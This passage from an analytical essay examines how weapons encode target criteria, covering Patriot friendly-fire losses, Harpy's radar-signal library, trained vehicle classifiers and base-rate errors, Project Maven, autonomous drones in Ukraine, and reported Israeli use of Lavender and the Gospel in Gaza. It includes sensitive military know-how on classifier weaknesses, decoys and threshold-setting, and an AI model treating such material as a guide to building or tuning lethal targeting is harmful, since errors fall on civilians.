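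In his account, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. Since the loss of the Tornado, commanders had kept their launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before the system fired. When the false track appeared, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, so a launcher fired at once. The interceptor uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight, and with no missile there, the seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

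If Central Command is right, the F/A-18 was a false match like the Tornado. Hawley's account, however, implies that the aircraft never fitted the profile for a ballistic missile, so tighter limits on speed or descent might not have saved it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and cautioned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of such incidents.

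#### The odds

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths, so the system had few missed matches among the threats that mattered most. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the same thirty days, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

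As with the farm machines in the valley, even a very accurate rule can produce several false matches when friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles. Suppose a rule matches every missile and wrongly matches only one friendly sortie in 10,000. Over 41,000 sorties, it would produce about four false matches alongside nine correct ones. The actual number of chances for a false match was greater, because around sixty Patriot units could each observe the same aircraft, and the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft.

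#### What the investigators recommended

The British board made twelve recommendations. Those the Ministry of Defence published include more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between airspace planners and those who run operations. The commander who reviewed the findings added that every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that a cockpit warning should come on whenever the IFF fails. These measures make it less likely that a friendly aircraft will fail to answer an IFF query, but they do not change how the Patriot computer classifies an aircraft that doesn't answer. The British could not change that themselves, and asked their liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did.

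The Defense Science Board also wanted the American military to fix Mode 4, which had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many earlier training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It called for safe return corridors for aircraft and better data sharing between air defence systems. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to match.

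### Harpy and the library of radar signals

The Defense Science Board counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery believed to be an enemy missile system. The attackers correctly identified the battery as an air defence site but were wrong about whose it was. The same problem affects weapons that recognise targets by their radar signals.

Harpy is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. Sari lists it with Phalanx among existing automated weapons. Harpy detects radar transmissions and compares them with a stored library of signals. If one matches, the drone dives into the transmitter. Its rules are library entries rather than limits on speed and height, but people still write them in advance.

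A radar signal is better evidence than most sensor patterns. Types of radar differ in frequency and pulse timing, so a close match is a strong sign that a certain type of radar is transmitting from a certain direction. An air defence radar is also military by nature, and one that is transmitting is probably not a wreck.

But a radar that matches the library may not be the enemy's. CSIS counts eighteen countries that operate Patriot. If such a library included the signal of Patriot's radar, it would match the radars of all eighteen, and any that an enemy had captured. The signal may also come from a decoy, because an army can set up cheap transmitters that imitate a radar. And when a crew switches its radar off, the munition has no signal to compare with the library. It then fails to recognize a lawful target, flies on, and may find something else.

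The signal also doesn't show what is around the radar, which could be on an empty hill or next to a block of flats. Yet the rule of proportionality requires the attacker to weigh the expected harm to the people in those flats. A mobile radar can drive from the hill to the flats while the munition is in the air, and its signal will still match the library.

A strict entry in the library will miss a radar that the enemy has modified, while a loose one may also match similar radars on ships or at civilian airports.

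### The case for and against rules

The main advantage of written rules is that people can read them. After the loss of the Tornado, the British board could identify a specific set of conditions, explain why they were so broad, and say what they should have been based on.

Someone could probably have found the problem before the war. The Royal Air Force had published procedures that set the speed and height at which aircraft should return to Ali Al Salem, and the Tornado followed them. Patriot's criteria described the flight profile of an anti-radiation missile. Anyone with access to both documents could have checked whether an aircraft that followed the procedures would meet the criteria. The board noted that the Tornado might have taken a different route if the procedures had reflected the positions of the Patriot batteries. Rules make such a check possible, but someone still has to do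 it, and few people can because the exact values are secret.

Rules are also easy to test and change. Engineers can raise a speed threshold, run the new rule on recorded tracks, and see exactly which results change. They can use one set of conditions in Iraq and another elsewhere. Testing is less conclusive for very rare errors, which may not appear in any practical number of trials.

The objection to rules is that people can write conditions only for situations they have thought of. One speaker at the ICRC meeting argued that every autonomous weapon contains a model of the environment it will operate in, and that it behaves unpredictably outside that environment. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle" because they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. An engineer at one of Patriot's main contractors told him that the logic of the system's automatic mode was adapted from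 Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could largely ignore friendly aircraft, because none fly that high and because almost any risk seemed acceptable in a nuclear war. Patriot had to use similar logic in airspace it shared with other aircraft.

Engineers can add a condition after each surprise, such as one that screens out tracks caused by interference. But each new condition deals only with a surprise that has already happened and may have killed someone. It can also interact with existing conditions. As the list grows, the rules become harder to read and lose some of their main advantage.

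The usual solution is to have a person handle whatever the rules do not cover. The Defense Science Board recommended this for Patriot, but Hawley has serious doubts, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automatic in practice. His account of the F/A-18 loss supports his doubts, because keeping the launchers on standby, which was meant to give people more control, created a new way to fire by accident.

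Hawley still thinks armies need automatic modes against large salvos of ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm any human crew. In other situations, he wants crews who have learned from difficult cases when to trust the system.

Rules seem to work best where the target moves differently from everything else around it and the user knows what else is in the air, as with mortar bombs falling on a base, and worst where friend and enemy fly at similar speeds and heights in the same airspace. The US Army changed its training and added oversight of firing decisions after 2003, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, particularly when a test did not follow its script.

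## Target criteria learned from examples

Rules about speed and heading are easy to write, but rules for what a missile launcher looks like to a camera are much harder, because its image changes with the angle, the light, the distance and anything in front of it. So engineers usually collect and label pictures of launchers and other vehicles, and a computer uses them to produce a program, called a trained classifier, that tells the two apart.

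A classifier turns an image into a score for each class on a list, such as "launcher", "tank" and "lorry". It calculates the scores through a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer runs labelled images through the classifier, compares the scores with the labels, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. A detector works in much the same way but also draws a box around each object.

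If a weapon uses a detector as its target profile, an object matches when its score for a target class is above a set number called the confidence threshold. After the loss of the Tornado, investigators could name the conditions that the aircraft had met, but nobody can read such conditions from a classifier's weights. The list of classes, the labelled images, the training objective and the threshold together make up the specification, and none of them contains a written definition of a target.

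### The list of classes

A classifier can distinguish only between the classes on its list. If the list has a single class for lorries, the weapon cannot treat an army lorry differently from a farmer's, however good its camera is.

Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available detectors on military footage in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. The detectors had learned from civilian pictures, so the researchers merged tanks, army trucks, cars and vans into one class, "vehicle". They also counted hot-air balloons from one civilian image collection as vehicles. Such a broad class was reasonable for testing whether detectors notice objects, and the researchers accepted that a person would still have to judge how threatening each vehicle was. If an autonomous weapon used the same class as its target criterion,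 a family car would meet it as well as a tank would.

A list of classes may also lack one it needs. Many classifiers can only assign the classes they have, so if there is no class for combine harvesters, a harvester gets the closest available label, even if the fit is poor. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) added the label "novel" for objects that fit none of the others. This helps only if the program can detect that an object is unfamiliar.

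Classes usually name a type of equipment but not its owner. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, and a "T-72" class covers all of them. As with Harpy's library of radar signals, the user has to know whose tanks are in the area.

The breadth of the classes can also affect whether American policy counts a weapon as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* suggests that "any armored vehicle" may be too broad to count as a "specific target group" for a semi-autonomous weapon, but notes that the Pentagon has not clearly defined the limit.

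### The labelled images

The classifier learns each class from labeled images, so wrong labels change what the class includes. If annotators label crane trucks as launchers, the classifier will learn to do the same. A test that uses labels from the same annotators will then count these mistakes as correct.

A classifier can also learn the wrong cue from correctly labelled examples. Suppose every launcher in a collection was photographed on a concrete training ground and every lorry on a road. The classifier could separate them by the surface alone. It would get excellent results on similar pictures, but miss launchers on roads and flag lorries in concrete car parks as launchers. Stein, Eker and colleagues call such cues "visual shortcuts" in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026).

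Small collections make this more likely, and researchers often have few military images. Stein and colleagues, most of whom work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 24 pictures of each of 15 vehicle types. Another TNO team had 16 training pictures for each of 18 types in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025). So few examples could work only because both teams started with models already trained on huge general collections. But two dozen pictures cannot show a vehicle from every angle, in every season and with every kind of damage.

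The outline of a tank can depend on who labels it. In the test by Liezenga and colleagues, the annotators included the gun barrel in the box around a tank. Some detectors left it out and were scored lower for it, even though they had found the tank.

### The training objective

The training objective is a formula for how bad each error is. A common one, for a single image, is

loss = −log p

where p is the score that the classifier gives the correct class, between 0 and 1. If p is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If p is 0.1, it is about 2.3. Training tries to make the average loss over all the images as small as possible.

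For the same p, this formula gives the same penalty for mistaking a school bus for a launcher as for mistaking one model of launcher for another. A commander would regard the first error as far worse. Engineers can give some errors more weight, but then someone has to decide how many missed launchers are as bad as one bus wrongly labelled a launcher. That is a decision about the target criteria, even if an engineer makes it while adjusting training settings.

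Engineers can also introduce mistakes when they choose which version of a classifier to keep. Stein and colleagues wanted a detector that could recognise camouflaged vehicles, but they kept the version that did best on uncamouflaged ones, which they acknowledge was not ideal.

### The confidence threshold

Setting the threshold means trading false matches against missed ones, as with the minimum speed in the missile battery's rule. The right setting depends on what happens after a match. Stein and colleagues accepted any score above 0.35 when they used a detector to draw boxes on computer-edited training pictures. This was acceptable because people then looked at the pictures and corrected the boxes.

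The chance that an object with a score of 0.9 is a launcher depends on how common launchers are where the weapon operates, though people can easily mistake the score for a 90% chance. Suppose that half the training images showed launchers, and that among similar images nine in ten objects with this score were launchers, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher where the weapon operates, the odds before looking at the image are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1. The same score then gives odds of 9 to 999, or a chance of less than 1%.

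### When launchers are rare

Counting vehicles makes the effect of rarity easier to see. Suppose a region has 100,000 vehicles, 100 of which are launchers, and a classifier catches 99% of the launchers but wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles. These numbers are invented.

The weapon finds 99 launchers but also flags 999 of the 99,900 other vehicles. Only about 9% of its 1,098 matches are launchers, so if it attacks a match picked at random, it will usually hit something else.

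In general, if b is the proportion of vehicles that are launchers, s the share of launchers that the classifier catches, and f the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, then

share of matches that are launchers = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Overall accuracy would hide the problem. This classifier is right about 99% of all vehicles, but one that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% and miss every launcher.

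A higher threshold usually lowers both s and f, while a different search area changes b. The table gives the share of matches that are launchers for three thresholds and three areas:

| Threshold | 1 launcher in 10,000 vehicles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 1% | 9% | 84% |
| Medium: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 8% | 47% | 98% |
| High: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 41% | 88% | 99.7% |

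The high threshold makes matches much more reliable but misses three launchers in ten. Searching a place where launchers are common, such as a launch site, makes matches just as reliable without missing more of the launchers there. But the commander has to know that launchers are common there, and that information is out of date once the launchers drive away.

Some American planners apply similar reasoning to a war at sea. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview with the journalist Katrina Manson about her book on Project Maven, discusses the argument that civilian ships would have had time to leave an area before a battle there. Software might then only need to detect a vessel, because nearly every vessel in the area would belong to the enemy. The argument makes sense if no other ships remain, but a fishing boat that never heard a warning to leave,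 or a damaged American ship, would still match the criteria.

The 1% in the example is also an average, and false matches may cluster. If one local model of bus closely resembles the launcher, the classifier may flag nearly every bus of that model, so the false matches would be concentrated around the depot and along the routes those buses use.

A weapon may also check each vehicle in many video frames. If a lorry had an independent 1% chance of a false match in each frame, it would have a 63% chance of at least one in 100 frames. Real frames resemble each other, so the true figure would probably be lower. Designers can require matches in several frames, but this does little to protect a lorry that looks like a launcher in all of them.

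### Tests on military vehicles

Researchers often score detectors by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. It combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct, over a range of confidence thresholds. A stricter version also requires the boxes to fit the objects closely. AP helps compare detectors, but it does not give the error rates at the one threshold a weapon would use.

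Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 frames recorded at a French military site and near a Norwegian testing facility. The footage was not public, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it. The best detector scored only 29.3 on the more lenient measure, which does not require boxes to fit objects closely. On the stricter measure, which does, none scored above 10 for small objects seen from the air. Small objects were those no larger than about 32 by 32 pixels, roughly the size at which a distant vehicle may appear.

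The researchers then trained the detectors further on civilian drone footage from China. The detector that had scored 29.3 improved from 18.7 to 25.8 on aerial pictures but fell from 29.7 to 21.9 on ground-level pictures. They concluded that military training images are still crucial. The low scores therefore suggest how detectors perform without such images and don't show what a purpose-built weapon could do. It's also hard to separate the effect of the camera's viewpoint from the effect of location, because all the aerial test footage came from France and all the ground test footage came from Norway.

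The detector that Stein and colleagues trained on military vehicles scored 86.6 on the stricter measure for ordinary pictures of seven vehicle types, but only 56.8 for the same types under camouflage. When the researchers used image-editing software to add camouflage to a quarter of the training pictures, the score for camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, with no loss on ordinary pictures. Drawing black bars across that quarter instead raised the score to 62.6.

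The test had 303 pictures of camouflaged vehicles, mostly close-ups taken from the ground. The vehicles were generally easy to see, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Confusing two types may do no harm if the criteria cover every armoured vehicle in an area that only the enemy occupies. But the test included both the Leopard 2, which Ukraine uses, and the T-90, which Russia uses, and confusing those two in Ukraine could lead a weapon to attack its own side.

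Training on more suitable pictures can help much more in clear conditions than in snow. Van Woerden and colleagues simulated snow by covering up to the whole of each picture with small grey dots. Before any training on military vehicles, one model correctly named 55.6% of clear pictures and kept an average of 54% of that accuracy across all levels of snow. After they trained its final stage on military pictures, it named 88% of the clear ones but kept only 36% of that accuracy in snow. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before training and 32% after. Real snow looks different from grey dots, and the team ran each test only once.

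A change of place can also make detectors less accurate. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) report in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* that vehicle detectors for aerial pictures get worse when the roads, vehicle types, weather or camera differ from those in training. They also improved their detectors with computer-generated pictures. This works best when developers can anticipate the change, but an enemy can keep inventing new ones.

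None of these tests measured how often detectors mistake decoys for real vehicles. A decoy is meant to fit the target profile, so a classifier that uses only outward appearance may be unable to tell it from a real vehicle. A second kind of sensor could help if the decoy does not imitate what that sensor measures. Good results on real vehicles are little evidence of how well a detector would reject decoys, with or without the second sensor.

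### Project Maven's early results

People still quote old figures for Project Maven. The figures come from several stages of its development and seem to measure different things.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cited a report that, a week after combat trials began, Maven's software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both could be true. If the software found 80 of 100 vehicles but also marked 100 other things as vehicles, more than half of its detections would be wrong. Kraus also describes a raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

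OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite pictures and asked soldiers to confirm it. Bloomberg later reported, and Nordot repeated, that in such tasks soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. The figures do not include how often soldiers or Maven mistook something else for a tank.

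Manson told Bateman that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. American staff gathered more satellite pictures and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. Each new version could match different objects, even though the soldiers were still looking for the same things.

The early percentages show how strongly the results of Maven's software depended on the pictures it had learned from. They do not describe the version that American forces used in the war against Iran in 2026.

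Putting such software on drones has also proved difficult. Manson said in her interview with Bateman that American attempts at automatic target recognition on drones had "not been successful". Algorithms based on Maven could sometimes recognise Chinese destroyers, but arrived late and were hard to fit to many kinds of drones.

### Drones in Ukraine

Many drones in the war in Ukraine use some form of machine recognition, but usually for only part of an attack. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes software that recognises and tracks targets or guides the drone at the end of its flight, and calls the use of AI "partial in scope". Commonly, a person selects the target and the drone keeps following it after jamming cuts the radio link. Russian developers claim that their Tyuvik drones work much like this, according to the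 Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators still chose the final target groups on their screens, although Just Security reports that the drones could identify and prioritise targets.

Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, the key feature of the Russian V2U drone was its ability to search for and select targets by itself. If this is correct, the V2U meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system when it operates that way.

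The Ukrainians recovered a V2U and published details of its parts. According to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, it has a small Chinese computer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a modem for mobile phone networks and only one satellite navigation receiver. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* adds that the drone navigates by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the ground. An operator can also fly it manually.

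These parts are consistent with the claim about target selection, because a computer of this kind can run a detector. But the drone also needs a computer to compare pictures of the ground, which it could do without selecting any targets. The published parts list doesn't include any classes, training images or thresholds, or show whether a person was flying the drone during a given strike. The recognition software itself would be better evidence, as would records from a strike that show what the drone detected and whether it received any commands.

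Analysts have not settled on how to describe the V2U either. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) states that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. But it also calls the V2U "fully autonomous" and states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The published evidence fits the first, more cautious statement better.

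A V2U that selects its own targets would recognise some much more easily than others. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers as very achievable, since they look unlike most other things at the front. But both armies also rely on civilian vehicles for transport, and Calibre Defence thinks a drone would find it very difficult to tell these from other civilian vehicles unless it saw uniformed soldiers get in. A developer could add "van" to the list of classes, but as with the ICRC's utility trucks, the drone would then also match civilians' vans.

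Less public evidence is available about another Russian drone, the Shahed MS001. A Ukrainian official called it a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Nvidia replied that its Jetson modules were not designed for military purposes and were not available in Russia. These statements don't establish whether the drone has such a module or what its software does.

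### Describing a target in words

Instead of a fixed list of classes, newer models can take a description in words, such as "self-propelled howitzer" or even a whole sentence. This looks like a return to criteria that people can read.

CLIP, the kind of model that van Woerden and colleagues tested, learns from pictures and their captions. It converts a picture and each candidate phrase into lists of numbers, then labels the picture with the phrase whose list is most similar to the picture's. A user can read the phrase, but which pictures match it depends on the weights the model learned from its training pictures and captions.

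The same words can therefore produce different target profiles. Van Woerden and colleagues gave several models the same list of 18 vehicle types without training them on military pictures. The original CLIP models correctly classified at most 34.8% of the clear pictures, while the best newer model correctly classified 88.5%. If engineers replaced one model with the other, the weapon would match different things even though the written description had not changed.

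Ranasinghe and colleagues found that changing the keyword changed a detector's confidence scores for the same picture, which made it hard to set a threshold. They settled on the single word "vehicle" to find objects and used a larger model to name each one. GPT-4o, one of the 2024 models they tested, correctly named roughly 70% of military vehicles at one or two kilometres but only about 35% at three to five kilometres.

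Even these figures depend on how the models' answers are interpreted. When the models could choose any name, their answers often differed from the official labels. The researchers treated the word a model used most often for each type of vehicle as the match for that type. This is a sensible way to handle synonyms, but it can also count a wrong word as correct if the model uses it consistently.

Some models can explain their answers. In one test by Ranasinghe and colleagues, a model first labelled a thermal picture of an armoured personnel carrier as a tank, then corrected itself after describing the vehicle's features. But given a badly degraded picture of a tank, a model called it a boat and explained that the "curved hull and the surrounding water" suggested a watercraft, which a reviewer who read only the explanation might well have believed.

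A description can also seem more specific to a picture than it is. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes a model trained to write captions for radar pictures of military vehicles. Each type of vehicle had a fixed caption, so the model could learn to produce the right one by recognising the type, without detecting each feature the caption mentioned.

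Written descriptions still have some value, because a reviewer can see that "any truck" is too broad, and comparing the phrase with the orders may reveal a misunderstanding. The danger is that people can type conditions that no picture can establish. CLIP will return a similarity score for "hostile vehicle" just as it does for "red vehicle", but the score measures only how much the picture resembles what the model learned to associate with the phrase.

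Describing targets in words makes the target criteria easier to read, but the target profile remains as hard to read as before. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes than those from 2024, but people will still have to test what a phrase matches in the conditions where they mean to use it. Ranasinghe and colleagues note that large models are hard to use in real time and suggest using them to train smaller, specialised ones. A weapon with one of these smaller models may not contain the phrase at all, and might again have only a list of classes, a threshold and millions of weights.

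## Criteria applied to people

A target profile for missiles only has to distinguish them from everything else in the sky. Little legal doubt remains after that, because a missile is never a civilian and cannot surrender. A profile for people has to do much more than distinguish them from everything else. Whether the law permits an attack on someone depends on their role, what they are doing, and whether they have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight, and much of this can change within seconds.

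Surrender is especially hard to recognise because, as the ICRC points out, the law prescribes no single way to do it. France and Belgium, for example, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a sign of wanting to negotiate. A soldier laying down his rifle and raising his hands may also move much like one about to shoulder it and fire, so a weapon that measures only posture and movement might confuse the two. People misread these gestures too, but they can shout a question and wait for an answer.

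A profile of a person can describe what someone looks like, how they behave, or what records show about them.

### Appearance

Heat sensors can pick out a human body, and a trained classifier may recognise a rifle or a uniform. Suppose a gun guards a fenced strip along a border and fires at anything with the heat and outline of a person carrying a rifle. An attacking soldier fits this profile, but so do the defenders' own patrol, a hunter who has come through the fence, and an attacker walking forward to hand over his weapon. If the designers also require an enemy uniform, the patrol and the hunter no longer match, but the surrendering soldier still does, and the gun would miss an enemy fighting in civilian clothes.

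In a 2019 policy note, Article 36 argued that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make its holder a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. This argument seems too strict for a battle between two uniformed armies, where a uniform is good evidence that someone is a combatant, though not that they are still fighting. It is much more convincing for wars against armed groups that wear no uniform.

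### Signature strikes

The United States has used patterns of behaviour as criteria in "signature strikes". These are drone attacks on groups of men whose identities the attackers do not know, but who show characteristics associated with terrorist activity. In other targeted killings, staff first identify a person and then look for him.

People intervene before and during each of these strikes, so the drones are not autonomous weapons. But some commentators cite the strikes as evidence that sensor data alone can identify a lawful target. Article 36, drawing on a 2013 article by the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, objects that the categories do not match the legal ones closely enough, and that the attackers have too little evidence that the people fitted them.

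An invented signature shows how these objections differ. Suppose the pattern is "several armed men loading crates onto a lorry at night near a known camp". Fighters do this, but so might smugglers, or traders in a region where many men carry rifles. If the drone's operators correctly see armed men loading crates, but the men are traders, the pattern is wrong. If the rifles were really shovels, the pattern might be sound but the evidence was bad. A better camera would help only with the second problem.

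### Lavender

Personal data can reveal things that a camera can't, such as whom somebody phones. *'Lavender'* (April 2024), an investigation by the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, described a program that used such data to rate people in Gaza. The investigation relied on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had used artificial intelligence to generate targets in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023.

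According to these officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

The program learned from data on known militants and then looked for the same features in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine" that uses hundreds or thousands of features. Its examples include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. People choose the first features, and the machine later finds others itself. Some of these features could become much less informative in a war, when civilians also lose their phones and flee their homes.

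Human Rights Watch (2024) studied a lecture that the head of data science at Unit 8200 gave in 2023. It believes the tool he described was either Lavender or one based on the same technology, and that the tool used "positive unlabeled learning". In this method, developers label some people as militants and leave everyone else unlabelled. The unlabelled group includes civilians and undiscovered militants, so the program has no confirmed civilians to learn from. It can find what the known militants have in common, but it has little evidence of how many civilians share those features. Human Rights Watch concludes that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork".

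The labels may also have been wrong. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A program trained on rescue workers' phone habits will tend to give other rescue workers high ratings. The officers said Lavender also sometimes marked police, militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

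#### The threshold

Officers chose the rating above which a person became a target, and they sometimes changed it. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that they lowered this threshold on days without enough targets because their superiors were shouting for more. He added that the army sometimes defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, and that the machine then marked many civil defence workers and police officers as targets.

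Broadening the definition and lowering the threshold work differently, although B. described both as setting the bar. A broader definition changes the target criteria, and a lawyer who reads it can object. A lower threshold leaves the written criterion as "Hamas operative" and changes only the target profile, so that people who resemble known operatives less closely now match the profile.

#### The error rate

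About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that 90% of them were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved the system for general use. Because the staff sampled only people who were already marked, this figure already reflects how rare militants are, unlike the 99% for the launcher classifier. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them were marked by mistake.

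The true error rate could well be higher. The staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also runs ministries and a police force, whereas the legal test is whether someone is a fighter. If they used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct match. The result also applies only to the threshold in use when they drew the sample, and a lower threshold would probably have produced a larger share of errors.

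+972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'*, published in November 2023, reported an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members. If 90% of the 37,000 people marked at the peak were militants, they numbered 33,300, which is more than that estimate. Members of Islamic Jihad might account for the difference, the estimate might have been too low, or more than 10% of the people marked might not have been militants.

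#### The human check

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. The officers said that for junior militants, they only had to confirm that the target was a man, for example by listening to his voice. They assumed the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

Checking that the target's voice was male could not detect a man marked by mistake, such as a militant's son or brother who had been given his phone. In earlier wars, officers had to cross-check evidence that a person was a senior member of the military wing before they could approve an attack on his home.

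The army also used a program called "Where's Daddy?", which tracked the phones of marked people and alerted officers when they came home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm how it works. It also says that a phone is an unreliable proxy for its owner, and that phone location data is not accurate enough to show that a particular person is in a particular place.

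Errors at the two stages accumulate. Suppose that 90% of the marked people were militants and, as a hypothetical figure, that 90% of phones were with the person the army expected. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, only 81% of alerts would concern a militant who had in fact come home.

### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings. According to +972 Magazine, its recommendations include the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. These homes are formally targeted as objects, but they are chosen because of a judgement about a person who lives there.

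Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said it had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that its new machine produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war. An officer who worked in the division Kochavi was describing said they followed a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth, and felt that their superiors judged them by the number of targets. A former intelligence officer said someone would look at each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it.

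Less information is available about how the Gospel works, but Human Rights Watch thinks it probably learns in the same way as Lavender. The Israeli military has openly acknowledged the system. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military said the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, but critics considered the system unproven at best.

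### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military rejects much of the account of Lavender in a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and denies that Lavender is a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It also denies using any artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions.

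According to the statement, the military assesses the expected civilian harm separately for each strike. Two of +972 Magazine's sources had said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior militant whom Lavender marked. In April 2024, a military spokesman publicly defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets (UPI, 2024).

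The denial of any predictive system is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture. In it, the head of data science described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said it had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, although he also stressed that people make the decisions. An Israeli officer has therefore described the ranking and threshold himself, but the claims about the 20-second checks, the 10% error rate and the lowering of the threshold come from anonymous sources.

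*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the evidence suggests a focus on speed over accuracy. But it cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the military's systems.

### The legal dispute

The military argues that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, as are civilians who directly participate in hostilities. It adds that commanders must judge proportionality on the information they have before a strike, and should not be judged by its results.

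Human Rights Watch accepts that the law of war allows attacks on valid military targets in their homes, provided the attackers meet all the law's other requirements. It objects that Lavender's assumptions come from an algorithm and from data that are probably biased and incomplete, rather than from the law of war. It argues that a suspicion score creates a presumption that people are targets, when the law presumes that they are civilians. It concludes that if Israeli forces acted on the output without sufficient scrutiny and harmed civilians, they violated the laws of war and may have committed war crimes. Other critics go further, and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the opposing accounts, quotes a description of Lavender as a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine".

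Much of this disagreement is about facts. Lavender's errors mattered less if analysts independently checked every name, because they were then using it mainly to choose whom to investigate. If they checked only for a man's voice, the score effectively determined who was a target. It would be very hard to argue in that case that the army had done everything feasible to verify each target, because it had required much more in earlier wars and knew that about one in ten of the people Lavender marked had been marked wrongly.

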